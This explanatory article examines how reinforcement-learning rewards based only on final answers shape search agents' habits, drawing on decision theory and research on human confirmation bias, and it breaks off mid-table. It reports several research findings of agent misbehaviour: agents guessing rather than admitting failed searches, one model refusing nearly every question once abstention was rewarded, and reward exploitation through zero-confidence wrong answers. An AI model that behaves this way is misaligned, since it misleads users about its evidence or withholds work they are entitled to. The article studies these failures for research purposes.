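# How outcome rewards shape the way AI agents search for evidence

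## How is a search agent trained on outcomes?

A search agent is a language model that issues queries to a search engine, reads the results and decides when to answer. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In many published methods, the score is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the final answer. Two attempts that end in the same answer therefore earn the same score, even if one relied on three good sources and the other on a guess. An agent trained this way might learn to look for support for an answer it already favours, stop before it has enough evidence, or avoid evidence against its answer.

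Search agents grew out of two simpler arrangements. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both. A classical search engine returns a ranked list and leaves the reader to interpret it. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a language model, which typically receives the results of one search and writes an answer from them. A search agent also decides when to search, how to word the query, and what to do with the results.

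### One trajectory from question to answer

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, queries, retrieved text and final answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. The question is in what city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The model writes that it needs to find this out and searches for "Curious fragrance information". The search engine returns an encyclopedia passage that names Britney Spears. The model then writes that it needs her birthplace, searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" and receives a passage that says she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It runs one more search, for the location of McComb, and answers "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference answer. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, wrote that the singer was Beyoncé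 and answered "Houston".

Jin and colleagues interpret the last search as self-verification, because the second passage already contained the answer. The search could confirm which state McComb is in but little else, since a query for McComb's location returns a page about McComb regardless of where Spears was born.

Ordinary software runs the loop. A prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information, and to put any query between two markers and its answer between two others. When the model closes a query, the software pauses it, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues from there. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence about rethinking. In Search-R1, the engine returned the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model had a budget of four actions.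 The prompt allows an answer as soon as the model finds that it needs no more outside knowledge, so within the budget the model controls when to stop. Jin and colleagues kept demands for reflection or particular problem-solving methods out of the prompt so that they could observe which habits emerged in training.

### Learning from a score

A developer could teach this loop by imitation, giving the model complete trajectories to copy. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that reinforcement learning needs questions with reference answers, an environment to search in and a reliable scoring rule, but no expert trajectories. Some developers start with a short round of imitation to teach the format, though Search-R1 was trained without this step. During reinforcement learning, the model writes an attempt, the rule scores it, and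 the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable. Over many rounds, the queries and stopping points that tend to accompany high scores become more common, whether or not they caused those scores.

Search-R1 scores answers by exact match. An attempt earns 1 if its answer equals the reference answer after simple normalisation, such as ignoring capitalisation, and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues added no bonus for tidy formatting and no learned scoring model, partly to avoid the extra computation and partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward.

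Exact match is easy to compute and hard to game, but it can mark a correct answer wrong. One question in Jin and colleagues' case studies asks for the title of the debut album by the rock band Weezer. The retrieved passage describes the album as self-titled and "often referred to as" The Blue Album. The model answered "Weezer", but the reference answer was "The Blue Album", so it scored 0. Jin and colleagues list the case among the failures and mention irrelevant passages as a cause, although the passage plainly supports the model's answer.

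The training questions came from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. The models were mainly the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and were trained for 500 steps.

A trajectory mixes text written by the model with passages returned by the search engine, and a naive update would train the model on both. Search-R1 masks the retrieved passages out of the training loss, the quantity that the algorithm minimises, so that only the tokens (words or word fragments) written by the model count. The passages still influence what the model writes next. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 exact match across seven sets of questions with the mask and 0.343 without it. Plain retrieval-augmented generation with a model of the same size reached 0.304.

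Search-R1 used models that are small by current standards, but *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the most widely adopted baseline with an outcome reward.

### How the score reaches each step

A raw score does not show how good an attempt was for that question, since many attempts at an easy question succeed. Jin and colleagues tried two algorithms that compare each score with a baseline. Their default, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to predict the expected score at each point in the trajectory. Their alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not use a critic. Li and colleagues report in their survey that GRPO has become the usual choice for search agents.

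Under GRPO the model makes several attempts at the same question, five in Search-R1, and the algorithm compares them with one another. The advantage *A* of an attempt is

*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the attempt's text more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. With exact match and five attempts, the values are:

| Correct attempts out of five | *A* of each correct attempt | *A* of each wrong attempt |
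|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 0 or 5 | none | none |

If only one of five attempts at a hard question succeeds, that success thus counts four times as much as each success on an easy question where four of five succeed. When all five attempts succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the reward signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantage on questions where nearly all attempts have the same outcome. It mentions a proposal to drop the division, though this would give less weight to rare successes on hard questions.

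Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* that every token the model wrote in an attempt receives the same *A*, whether it belongs to the reasoning, a query or the final answer. Had GRPO scored the fragrance trajectory, the search for McComb's location would have received the same credit as the query that turned up Britney Spears. A search that finds the decisive passage also loses credit if the model then misreads that passage. In a Search-R1 run on a 3-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of the search tokens leading up to the first passage that contained the answer were in attempts that went on to answer wrongly. PPO's critic can in principle tell the steps of a trajectory apart, but it too learns only from the final score.

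### Three kinds of final score

Exact match is one of several scores that use a rule to compare the answer with a reference answer. Another, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. These scores suit short factual answers but not reports, because many different reports could be equally good.

A second kind of score comes from a language model that judges correctness. The judge reads the question, the agent's answer and the reference, and decides whether the answer means the same as the reference, so "Weezer" would have a fair chance of passing. *HaPRL* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images, uses a fixed judge that returns 0 or 1. The grading prompts in *DAGent* (2026) are used for evaluation, not training, but they show what a judge typically checks. The judge extracts the final answer, ignoring how the agent reached it, and rejects it if it contradicts the reference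 or lacks essential identifying detail.

Judges can also score long reports. OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025) describes a commercial web research agent trained by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. A model graded its responses against reference answers or, for open-ended tasks, against rubrics (lists of criteria). In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge gives a report 0 to 4 points on each criterion. With a rubric, a judge can check facts and reasoning separately, but the quality of the scores is limited by the quality of the criteria.

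The third kind of score is a reader's approval. People or models compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict those choices and use its prediction as the training score. This score doesn't use a reference answer, so a persuasive report with a wrong conclusion can score well. Predicting approval of research reports is also difficult. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of models that make these predictions, finds that language-model judges are more accurate than conventional reward models but are still limited by imprecise criteria and gaps in their knowledge.

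A process reward, by contrast, is a training score for intermediate steps, such as a query or the use of a source.

### What would count as a bad search habit

The first suspected side effect is confirmatory search, in which an agent runs searches whose expected results support its current answer whether or not that answer is true. Suppose the model that answered "Houston" had been able to search and had looked up "Beyoncé birthplace". It could have taken the result, Houston, as confirmation, although that result has no bearing on who made the fragrance. A query about the fragrance itself could have exposed the mistake. The evidence for confirmatory search is that an agent's queries favour its current answer, and do so more than its queries on the same question when it starts without that answer. Naming the answer in a query is not enough, since "Is Curious by Beyoncé?" might well bring up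 the page on Spears.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how far an agent's search results lean toward one answer. They generated small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 documents and gave each document a hidden label for the answer it supports, if any. For every page of results, they counted the documents supporting each answer and ignored the neutral ones. Because the facts are invented, the model can't answer from memory.

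Early stopping, the second suspicion, shows up as a premature answer, one the agent gives before it has retrieved enough evidence to support it. The number of searches is a poor guide, because a single search is enough for some questions. In one failed trajectory from Jin and colleagues, the model had to name the award for which the expanded version of a 2008 magazine article, "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?", was a finalist. It searched three times with nearly the same query, and each time the engine returned a passage about the original article. The model then answered "National Magazine Award", which none of the passages supports; the reference answer was the Pulitzer Prize. Other trajectories in the paper reach four searches before the answer, so this one had apparently not run out of budget. A fair count of premature answers has to exclude those an agent gives because its budget has run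 out.

The third suspicion is that the agent avoids counter-evidence, meaning evidence against the answer it currently favours. To observe this, a researcher must know that the agent could have found such evidence, and then show that the agent retrieves it less often, or leaves it unopened, when the agent favours the answer it contradicts. Xiao and Yu record whether a document supporting the correct answer appears in the results, whether the agent opens it, and what the agent finally answers. An agent that opens the document but still answers wrongly has overridden the evidence rather than avoided it. Search-R1 pastes passages straight into the text, so its model cannot leave one unopened. It could avoid counter-evidence only through its choice of queries or by stopping its search.

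Any of these observations would show that the agent has a habit, but not what caused it. To attribute the habit to outcome training, a study must also show that the base model had less of it before search training.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the habits

Most papers on search agents report how often the final answer is right. That figure can improve while the search gets worse, because a model can often answer from memory. Zhao and colleagues checked 9,000 training questions against the usual copy of Wikipedia and found that it lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of them. A model being trained with the Search-R1 recipe still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once, including 831 that it answered correctly on every attempt. On the other 866, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and GRPO updates the model only on questions with mixed results like these. Some of the successes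 may have come from other pages that happened to contain the answer, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that most were correct guesses from memory. The updates reinforced the searches in the successful attempts along with the guesses.

To measure the evidence behind correct answers, Liu and colleagues sorted attempts by whether any retrieved passage contained the reference answer and whether the final answer was right. Accuracy counts correct answers equally with or without such a passage. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require two or more facts, Search-R1 training raised exact match for the 3-billion-parameter model from 12% to 28%, but the share of correct answers with such a passage fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. On MuSiQue, another set of this type, the share fell from 88.3% to 71.8% while accuracy again rose.

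These two sets are the striking cases. Averaged over all seven, the share barely moved, from 75.0% to 76.9%. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the test is loose, since a passage can contain the right words without supporting the answer. Even so, a reader who saw only Bamboogle's accuracy figures would have concluded that the agent had become better at research.

A fall in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. When Xiao and Yu planted a wrong hypothesis in the user's request, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 42.0 percentage points of accuracy and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next lost 34.0. But GPT-5.6 Sol retrieved counter-evidence 41.0 points less often than it did without the hypothesis, while Qwen3-Next retrieved it only 9.5 points less often. Most of Qwen3-Next's additional errors must therefore have arisen later, in what it opened or in what it concluded. Xiao and Yu did not vary how the models were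 trained, so their results can't show whether outcome rewards are responsible. Finding out would require examining the queries and the documents as well as the answers.

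## Which search habits does a reward for correct answers favour?

A reward for correct answers favours a search to the extent that the search makes the final answer more likely to be right. For a simple question, we can calculate the size of that effect and work out which search habits training should strengthen and which it should leave unchanged. The agent does not need to do this calculation, because training strengthens whatever tends to accompany high scores.

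### What is one more check worth?

Suppose an agent has to name the town where a singer was born and has narrowed the choice to two towns, A and B. It gives A a probability *p* of at least one half, and over many such questions A is right in a proportion *p* of them. The agent can check its answer with one more search, which points to the correct town with probability *q*, whichever town that is.

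Without the check, the agent answers A and is right with probability *p*. With the check, a result that points to A leaves the answer as it was. A result that points to B lowers the agent's belief in A, by Bayes' rule, to

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

This is below one half exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. In that case the agent should answer with whichever town the check points to, and it will be right with probability *q*. Otherwise it should answer A regardless of the result. The check therefore adds to expected accuracy

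max(0, *q* − *p*)

The gain is 0.20 when *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.9. If *p* rises to 0.95 with the same check, the gain is zero because no result would change the agent's answer. Even after a result that points to B, the agent would still believe A with probability 0.68.

The calculation is a special case of a theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, credits the theorem to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good and traces it back to unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Someone who sees the evidence before deciding can choose the best act for each possible result, or ignore the result and choose the act they would have chosen without it. Seeing the evidence therefore raises the expected payoff unless the same act is best whatever the result. For an agent rewarded only for correct answers, the acts are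 the possible answers.

The theorem assumes that the decision maker interprets the evidence correctly and then chooses the best action. If irrelevant passages can confuse a language model, it does not meet this assumption and may answer worse after a search than before.

The zero value of a check at *p* = 0.95 also depends on it being the agent's last check. If two independent checks with *q* = 0.9 both pointed to B, the agent's belief in A would drop to 0.19 and its answer would change. Before running either check, the agent can expect the pair to raise its accuracy by 0.031. An agent that values its searches one at a time would miss this gain and stop too soon.

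### Evidence that changes only confidence

At *p* = 0.95 the single check is still informative. If it points to A, the agent's belief in A rises to 0.994, and if it points to B, that belief falls to 0.68. Someone acting on the answer would want to know which result the check gave, but a correct answer earns the same reward in both cases.

A developer can reward this kind of evidence by asking the agent to state its confidence and scoring the statement with a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best expected score to an agent that states its true probability of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the agent is right with probability *p*, its expected loss is

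*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right disappears when *c* = *p*, so the agent does best by reporting its actual confidence. The second term is the loss that remains because the agent is unsure, which is 0.0475 at *p* = 0.95. The check points to A with probability 0.86, leaving a loss of 0.0058, and to B with probability 0.14, leaving a loss of 0.218. The average is about 0.0355, so the check reduces the expected Brier loss by a quarter without affecting accuracy.

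*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the Brier reward from many hypothetical users, each of whom accepts an answer only if the agent's confidence is above some threshold. The reward is the average of the scored outcomes for these users, with thresholds ranging from 0 to 1. This derivation explains the difference. If the agent's confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.68, its answer stays the same, but many of these users would no longer accept it.

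Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier loss of the model's stated confidence. They proved that this combined reward is highest when the model gives its most probable answer and states the true probability that it is right. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but one or both of the relevant ones were sometimes missing. The model answered 62.1% of questions correctly with the combined reward and 63.0% with the plain one. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 with the combined reward and 0.37 with the plain one. The model could not search, so the experiment does not show whether such a reward makes an agent look for more evidence.

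The combined reward did more harm with search agents. When Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added it to the Search-R1 recipe in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under this reward, any answer stated with zero confidence scores 0, whether it is right or wrong. An agent can therefore settle into giving wrong answers with zero confidence, which avoids a penalty, even though the theorem shows that a better policy exists. Xuan and colleagues fixed this by giving every correct answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer a reward of at most 0. Accuracy was then 45.5%, and the calibration error was 0.303, compared with 0.528 under the original reward.

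The same study measured the model's confidence when the reward did not depend on it. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset that the model got wrong in every set-up, its average stated confidence was 0.879 without search, 0.901 when a prompt told it to search and 0.948 after reinforcement learning with Search-R1. But confidence in wrong answers fell after reinforcement learning when the model used a code interpreter to answer mathematical questions. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something, and the agent treats getting any results as support for its answer.

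### When should the agent stop?

If searching carries no penalty, a reward for correct answers never favours stopping before a useful check, but it does not discourage useless checks either. A check that could not change the agent's answer does not affect its average score, so training does not systematically make such checks more or less common.

A cost per search changes this. If the developer subtracts *k* from the reward for every search, one last check is worth running when

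*q* − *p* > *k*

With *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.05, the agent should run the check if *p* is below 0.85. In general, it should stop when no plan for further searching has an expected gain greater than its expected cost. A plan can be worthwhile even if its first step alone is not. At *p* = 0.95, for example, the agent could run one check and add a second only if the first pointed to B. This plan takes 1.14 searches on average and has an expected gain of 0.031, so it is worthwhile if each search costs less than about 0.027.

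Comparing every plan takes a lot of work, but *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies a shortcut to people who review documents for lawsuits or medical reviews. Stopping is certainly right once even perfect information would be worth less than the next search costs. In the two-town example, perfect information adds 1 − *p*, so at *p* = 0.95 the agent should stop if the next search costs more than 0.05.

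*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ for each search. The agent should search when γ times its accuracy after searching, *q*, exceeds its current accuracy, *p*. With γ = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, the product is 0.675, so an agent with *p* = 0.7 should answer without searching.

Both versions of the rule require the agent to know how much a search would help, which is hard to predict. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) saved agents' work at various points and continued it repeatedly in two ways: the agent either answered from what it had or could search up to three more times. On a test set of 400 questions, permission to search raised the share of correct answers from 69.38% to 73.56% and the average number of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. At those averages, the gain in accuracy would offset a penalty of about 0.7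 percentage points per thousand extra tokens.

The gain from searching varies widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points on a second set of 1,632 questions. Ning and colleagues fitted several fairly simple statistical models to earlier runs, and none explained as much as 2% of that variation. The models could predict which questions were hard, but not which ones a search would help with. If the agent has no better clues, it cannot apply the stopping rule to individual questions, however its developers set the reward.

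Training that penalises each action can also teach a model a fixed routine instead of how to adapt to the penalties. Ding and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model data files of unknown format. It could test the format first or run its code straight away. The penalties for the two actions varied from task to task, and so did the better order. After reinforcement learning on the discounted reward, the model tested first every time, whatever the penalties. It adapted to them when its prompt included estimated probabilities for each format, but the average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. This shows that a sensible routine can score almost as well as real judgement, so the reward pushes a model only weakly from one to the other.

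### Two queries under two rewards

So far the agent has had only one kind of check, but its choice of query matters more for confirmatory search. Suppose it believes A with probability 0.7 and can run one of two queries. The discriminating query is a search for the singer's birthplace. The confirmatory query combines the singer's name with town A's name and will probably return pages that mention both, since singers perform in many towns where they were not born.

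| | Discriminating query | Confirmatory query |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of support for A if A is true | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance of support for A if B is true | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Overall chance of support for A | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Belief in A after support | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Belief in A without support | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Expected accuracy after the query | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.20 | 0.01 |

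A reward for correct answers strongly favours queries that distinguish between candidate answers over queries that look for support for one of them. Searching for support will probably turn some up even if the answer is wrong, so the agent learns little from it except in the rare case when it finds none.

Suppose instead that the reward comes from a user who believes A and approves of an answer only if it is A and comes with supporting evidence. Approval is worth 1 and anything else 0. The expected reward is then the overall chance that the query returns support for A, which is 0.66 for the discriminating query and 0.92 for the confirmatory one, so the confirmatory query is now the better choice. An agent trained on this score would do best with a query that returned support for A every time. If the score mixes correctness and approval, the confirmatory query is better once approval makes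 up more than about 42% of the score. How closely real approval scores resemble this user's is an empirical question, discussed under "What changes when a reader's approval is the reward?".

In some models of ideal decision makers, a person who cares only about being right should often prefer sources that lean towards what they already believe. This is an objection to the claim that rewards for correct answers work against one-sided search. In Che and Mierendorff (2018), *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, a decision maker chooses between two actions, A and B, is penalised for time spent on research, and divides attention between two biased sources. One source reports in favour of A whenever A is the right action and usually when it is not, but occasionally provides conclusive evidence for B. The other source is its mirror image. A decision maker who is very sure should act at once.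 One who is fairly sure should follow the source that leans towards their current belief, and one who is unsure should follow the source that leans against it, provided that the time penalty is small enough.

A one-step version, in which the agent initially believes A with probability *p* = 0.7, shows why. If the like-minded source disproves A in half the cases where A is false, consulting it adds 0.15 to expected accuracy, because the agent switches to B in exactly those cases. If the opposed source proves A in half the cases where A is true, consulting it adds nothing to expected accuracy, because the agent still answers A when no proof appears and its belief in A falls to 0.54.

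Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, reach a similar result using quantum probability. In their model, the source that minimises the chance of error moves closer to a hypothesis as belief in that hypothesis grows. They take this to mean that confirmation bias can be rational. The result depends on the unusual assumption that the available sources' reports need not have a joint probability distribution, and it is unclear whether anything like this holds for web pages.

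The like-minded sources in both models can still prove the decision maker wrong. In the limiting case of Brody and colleagues' model, the preferred source always affirms the hypothesis if it is true, so a denial would refute it. Choosing such a source is not confirmatory search as defined earlier, because the source's expected report depends on whether the answer is true. The models therefore imply that researchers can't detect confirmatory search just by checking whether an agent consults sources friendly to its answer, since doing so may be the most useful test the agent has. Researchers also have to ask how those sources would have reported if the answer were false.

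### Why guessing beats abstaining

When an agent finds nothing useful, it has to decide whether to answer. Under exact match, a wrong answer and an admission that the evidence is insufficient both score 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.05) than the admission. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, and notes that the same argument applies to models that can search.

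In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. Across three sets of questions that require several facts, the model abstained on only 1.7% of questions, answered 49.3% correctly and got 49% wrong.

An agent rewarded for correct answers still has a reason to search, because a guess is more often right after a useful search. The incentive to guess matters when the search has failed, since the agent can then expect more reward from an unsupported answer than from honestly reporting the failure.

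Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out a limitation of training with a fixed penalty: the model learns one threshold, and a developer who wants another has to train again.

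Such a penalty also makes more searches worthwhile. Under the plain reward, the check with *q* = 0.9 added nothing for the agent at *p* = 0.95. With a penalty of 9, the agent's expected score is 0.50 if it answers at once. The expected score is 0.81 if it runs the check first, answers A when the result points to A and abstains when the result points to B. The check now helps because a result pointing to B, though still too weak to justify answering B, is strong enough to justify abstaining.

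Rewarding abstention directly is riskier. Zhang and colleagues gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining to a model that had not first learned to search by imitation, and the model ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. They attribute such collapses to abstaining being easier than searching in several steps. GRPO may have contributed because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts, which removes their scale. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention receives an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. A model that fails most questions early in training would produce many such groups.

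The outcome was less extreme when the model had first been trained by imitation. A reward of 0.2 for abstaining led it to refuse 23.9% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 64.9%, but its accuracy across all questions fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

### From incentives to habits

The calculations above describe expected scores, but training uses the scores of individual attempts. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the birthplace question and six are correct. One of the six is a lucky guess, and in another the agent checked both towns against a reliable biography. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the guess and the careful check receive the same advantage as every other correct attempt, (1 − 0.75)/0.433, or about +0.58.

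*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GRPO that also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. As a result, a long, careful attempt that succeeds gets less reinforcement per token than a short, correct guess. The division also reduces the penalty per token on long attempts that fail, so searches could become longer or shorter overall.

The argument that correctness rewards discipline search depends on averages, because guesses are right only some of the time. If guessing is right 70% of the time and checking 90%, then in a large group with equal numbers of both, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Guesses then have an average advantage of −0.25 and checks one of +0.25. Over many questions, checking becomes more common, even though a correct answer earns the same reward whether the agent guessed or checked.

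*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which describes a method for generating training tasks from problems with known solutions, gives examples of this discipline. In one task, an agent paid to inspect any of 14 candidates before choosing one. The untrained model found the best option early but still inspected all the others, at a total cost of 134, for a net value of −40.71. The trained model chose the same option after eight inspections costing 27, for a net value of 66.29. In another task, the untrained model decided after seeing only part of the information, while the trained model examined all eight items first. Training shortened the search in the first task and lengthened it in the second, in line with the stopping rule. These are selected pairs of trajectories, and the score in the first task included the cost of searching, which an exact-match reward does not.

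The smaller the difference in accuracy between two search habits, the more attempts it takes to detect. If a good check raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9, the expected difference equals its standard error after about eight attempts with the check and eight without. For the confirmatory query, which raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.71, this takes roughly 4,200 attempts with the query and as many without. A correctness reward can therefore teach an agent fairly quickly to prefer a good check to no check, but a nearly useless query can persist for a long time if the base model already tends to issue it.

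Wang and colleagues found that search flaws persisted in a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for exact-match answers. In 23.36% of attempts, the model skipped searching, repeated a query word for word or wrote a malformed one. Those attempts had an exact-match rate of 19.78%, compared with 52.04% for the rest. Hard questions could cause both the flaws and the wrong answers, so the gap does not measure how much the flaws reduced accuracy.

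How much an agent learns to check its answers also depends on the training questions. If it can answer most of them from memory, its *p* is high before it searches, so few checks could change its answer and the reward does little to encourage checking. The agent might learn from such questions that one quick search is enough and keep the habit on questions about recent events, where its memory is unreliable and a second search would be far more useful.

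## How do people search when they favour one answer?

Training on outcomes can leave a nearly useless search habit in place if the base model already has it. Psychologists have studied such habits in people since at least 1960, and their work suggests which habits search agents may have and several ways to test for them.

### Testing a guess that is too narrow

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule, which they had to discover. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether the set conformed. He asked the students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Those who announced a wrong rule could continue, up to a total of 45 minutes.

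This rule is so broad that most natural guesses are special cases of it. A student who suspects that the numbers increase by two can try 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, and will hear "yes" every time. Six students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. The six who were right had tried 8.0 sets on average by then, compared with 3.68 for the 22 who were wrong. Many students therefore stopped too early, as well as choosing uninformative tests, although Wason had asked them to use as few sets as possible.

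To measure how students tested their ideas, Wason compared each reason they gave with the set of numbers it accompanied and with every later set. He divided the number of incompatible pairs by the number of compatible ones. The ratio averaged 1.79 for students whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong.

One student tried 8, 10, 12 because two is added each time, then 14, 16, 18 and 20, 22, 24 because they are even numbers in order, then 1, 3, 5 because two is added again. She then announced, wrongly, that the rule was to add two each time. Only two of the ten pairs of reasons and sets are incompatible, because 1, 3, 5 are not even, so her ratio is 0.25 (two incompatible pairs to eight compatible ones). She announced three more wrong rules, all describing equally spaced numbers, before she found the right one. A successful student tried nine sets, including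 6, 4, 2 and 1, 17, 23, and had a ratio above 2. Each of her sets fits the reason she wrote beside it, but her ratio is high because her ideas kept changing and her later sets contradicted her earlier ideas.

A high ratio therefore doesn't show that someone was trying to refute their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the ratio for language models, comparing each test only with the model's guess at that moment. The human and model ratios measure different things, so their values are not directly comparable.

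### When expecting a "yes" is good practice

Wason's result became a standard illustration of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that it shows something less damning. In their view, people follow a positive test strategy, which means that they examine cases where they expect to find the property they are trying to predict. A positive test can prove a guess wrong, depending on how the guess relates to the truth. For a student who guesses "increasing by two", there are three main possibilities:

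| True rule | Can a set that increases by two expose the mistake? | Can any other set expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 conforms |
| Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not conform | Yes: 4, 6, 2 conforms |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not conform | No |

In Wason's task, the student's guess is narrower than the true rule, so testing sets that fit the guess cannot reveal the mistake. When the guess is broader than the rule, only sets that fit the guess can reveal the mistake, and a student who tried only sets that break it would never find out.

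People usually don't know which case they are in, but they may know how common the property is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have a disease and that a doctor's hypothesis about risk factors also picks out 100 people, 60 of whom have it. If the doctor examines someone who fits the hypothesis, the chance of finding an error is 40 in 100, or 40%. If the doctor examines someone who does not fit it, the chance is 40 in 900, or about 4%. Klayman and Ha derive the general relationship. If the property occurs in a proportion *t* of all cases and the hypothesis covers the same proportion, then

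(chance that a positive test exposes an error) / (chance that a negative test exposes an error) = (1 − *t*) / *t*

Positive tests are thus more likely to expose an error whenever the property occurs in fewer than half of all cases. Wason's rule meets that condition, since only about a sixth of all sets of three numbers are in increasing order. The other assumption fails, because "increasing by two" covers a far smaller share of the sets than the true rule.

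An experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980), described by Klayman and Ha, suggests that people can solve Wason's problem without trying to refute anything. The experimenters called sets that fit the rule DAX and all other sets MED. Participants treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both. They ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but their success rate rose greatly. A search agent that looked for support for each of two rival answers would do something similar.

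The difficulty may also come partly from having to generate a hypothesis and test it at the same time. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them. They used a different strategy in Wason's task, where they also had to generate the hypotheses. Search agents normally have to generate and assess hypotheses too.

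### Choosing which sources to read

Participants in Wason's task could not know in advance whether a test result would support their guess, but people choosing between articles can often tell from the title whether an article agrees with them. Psychologists call a preference for material that supports one's views selective exposure. In a typical experiment, participants make a decision or state an opinion and then choose from a list of articles, half of which support their view.

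In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) combined 91 such studies, with just under 8,000 participants in 300 groups. They left out studies of positive testing because, as Klayman and Ha argue, a question chosen to fit a hypothesis can still receive an answer that contradicts it. The average preference for supporting material was *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Hart and colleagues convert this into odds of 1.92, which would mean that people choosing between one supporting and one opposing article picked the supporting one about 66% of the time.

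The preference varied a great deal between conditions. The percentages below apply the same conversion to other averages from the meta-analysis:

| Condition | *d* | Supporting article chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to the person's values | 0.51 | 72% |
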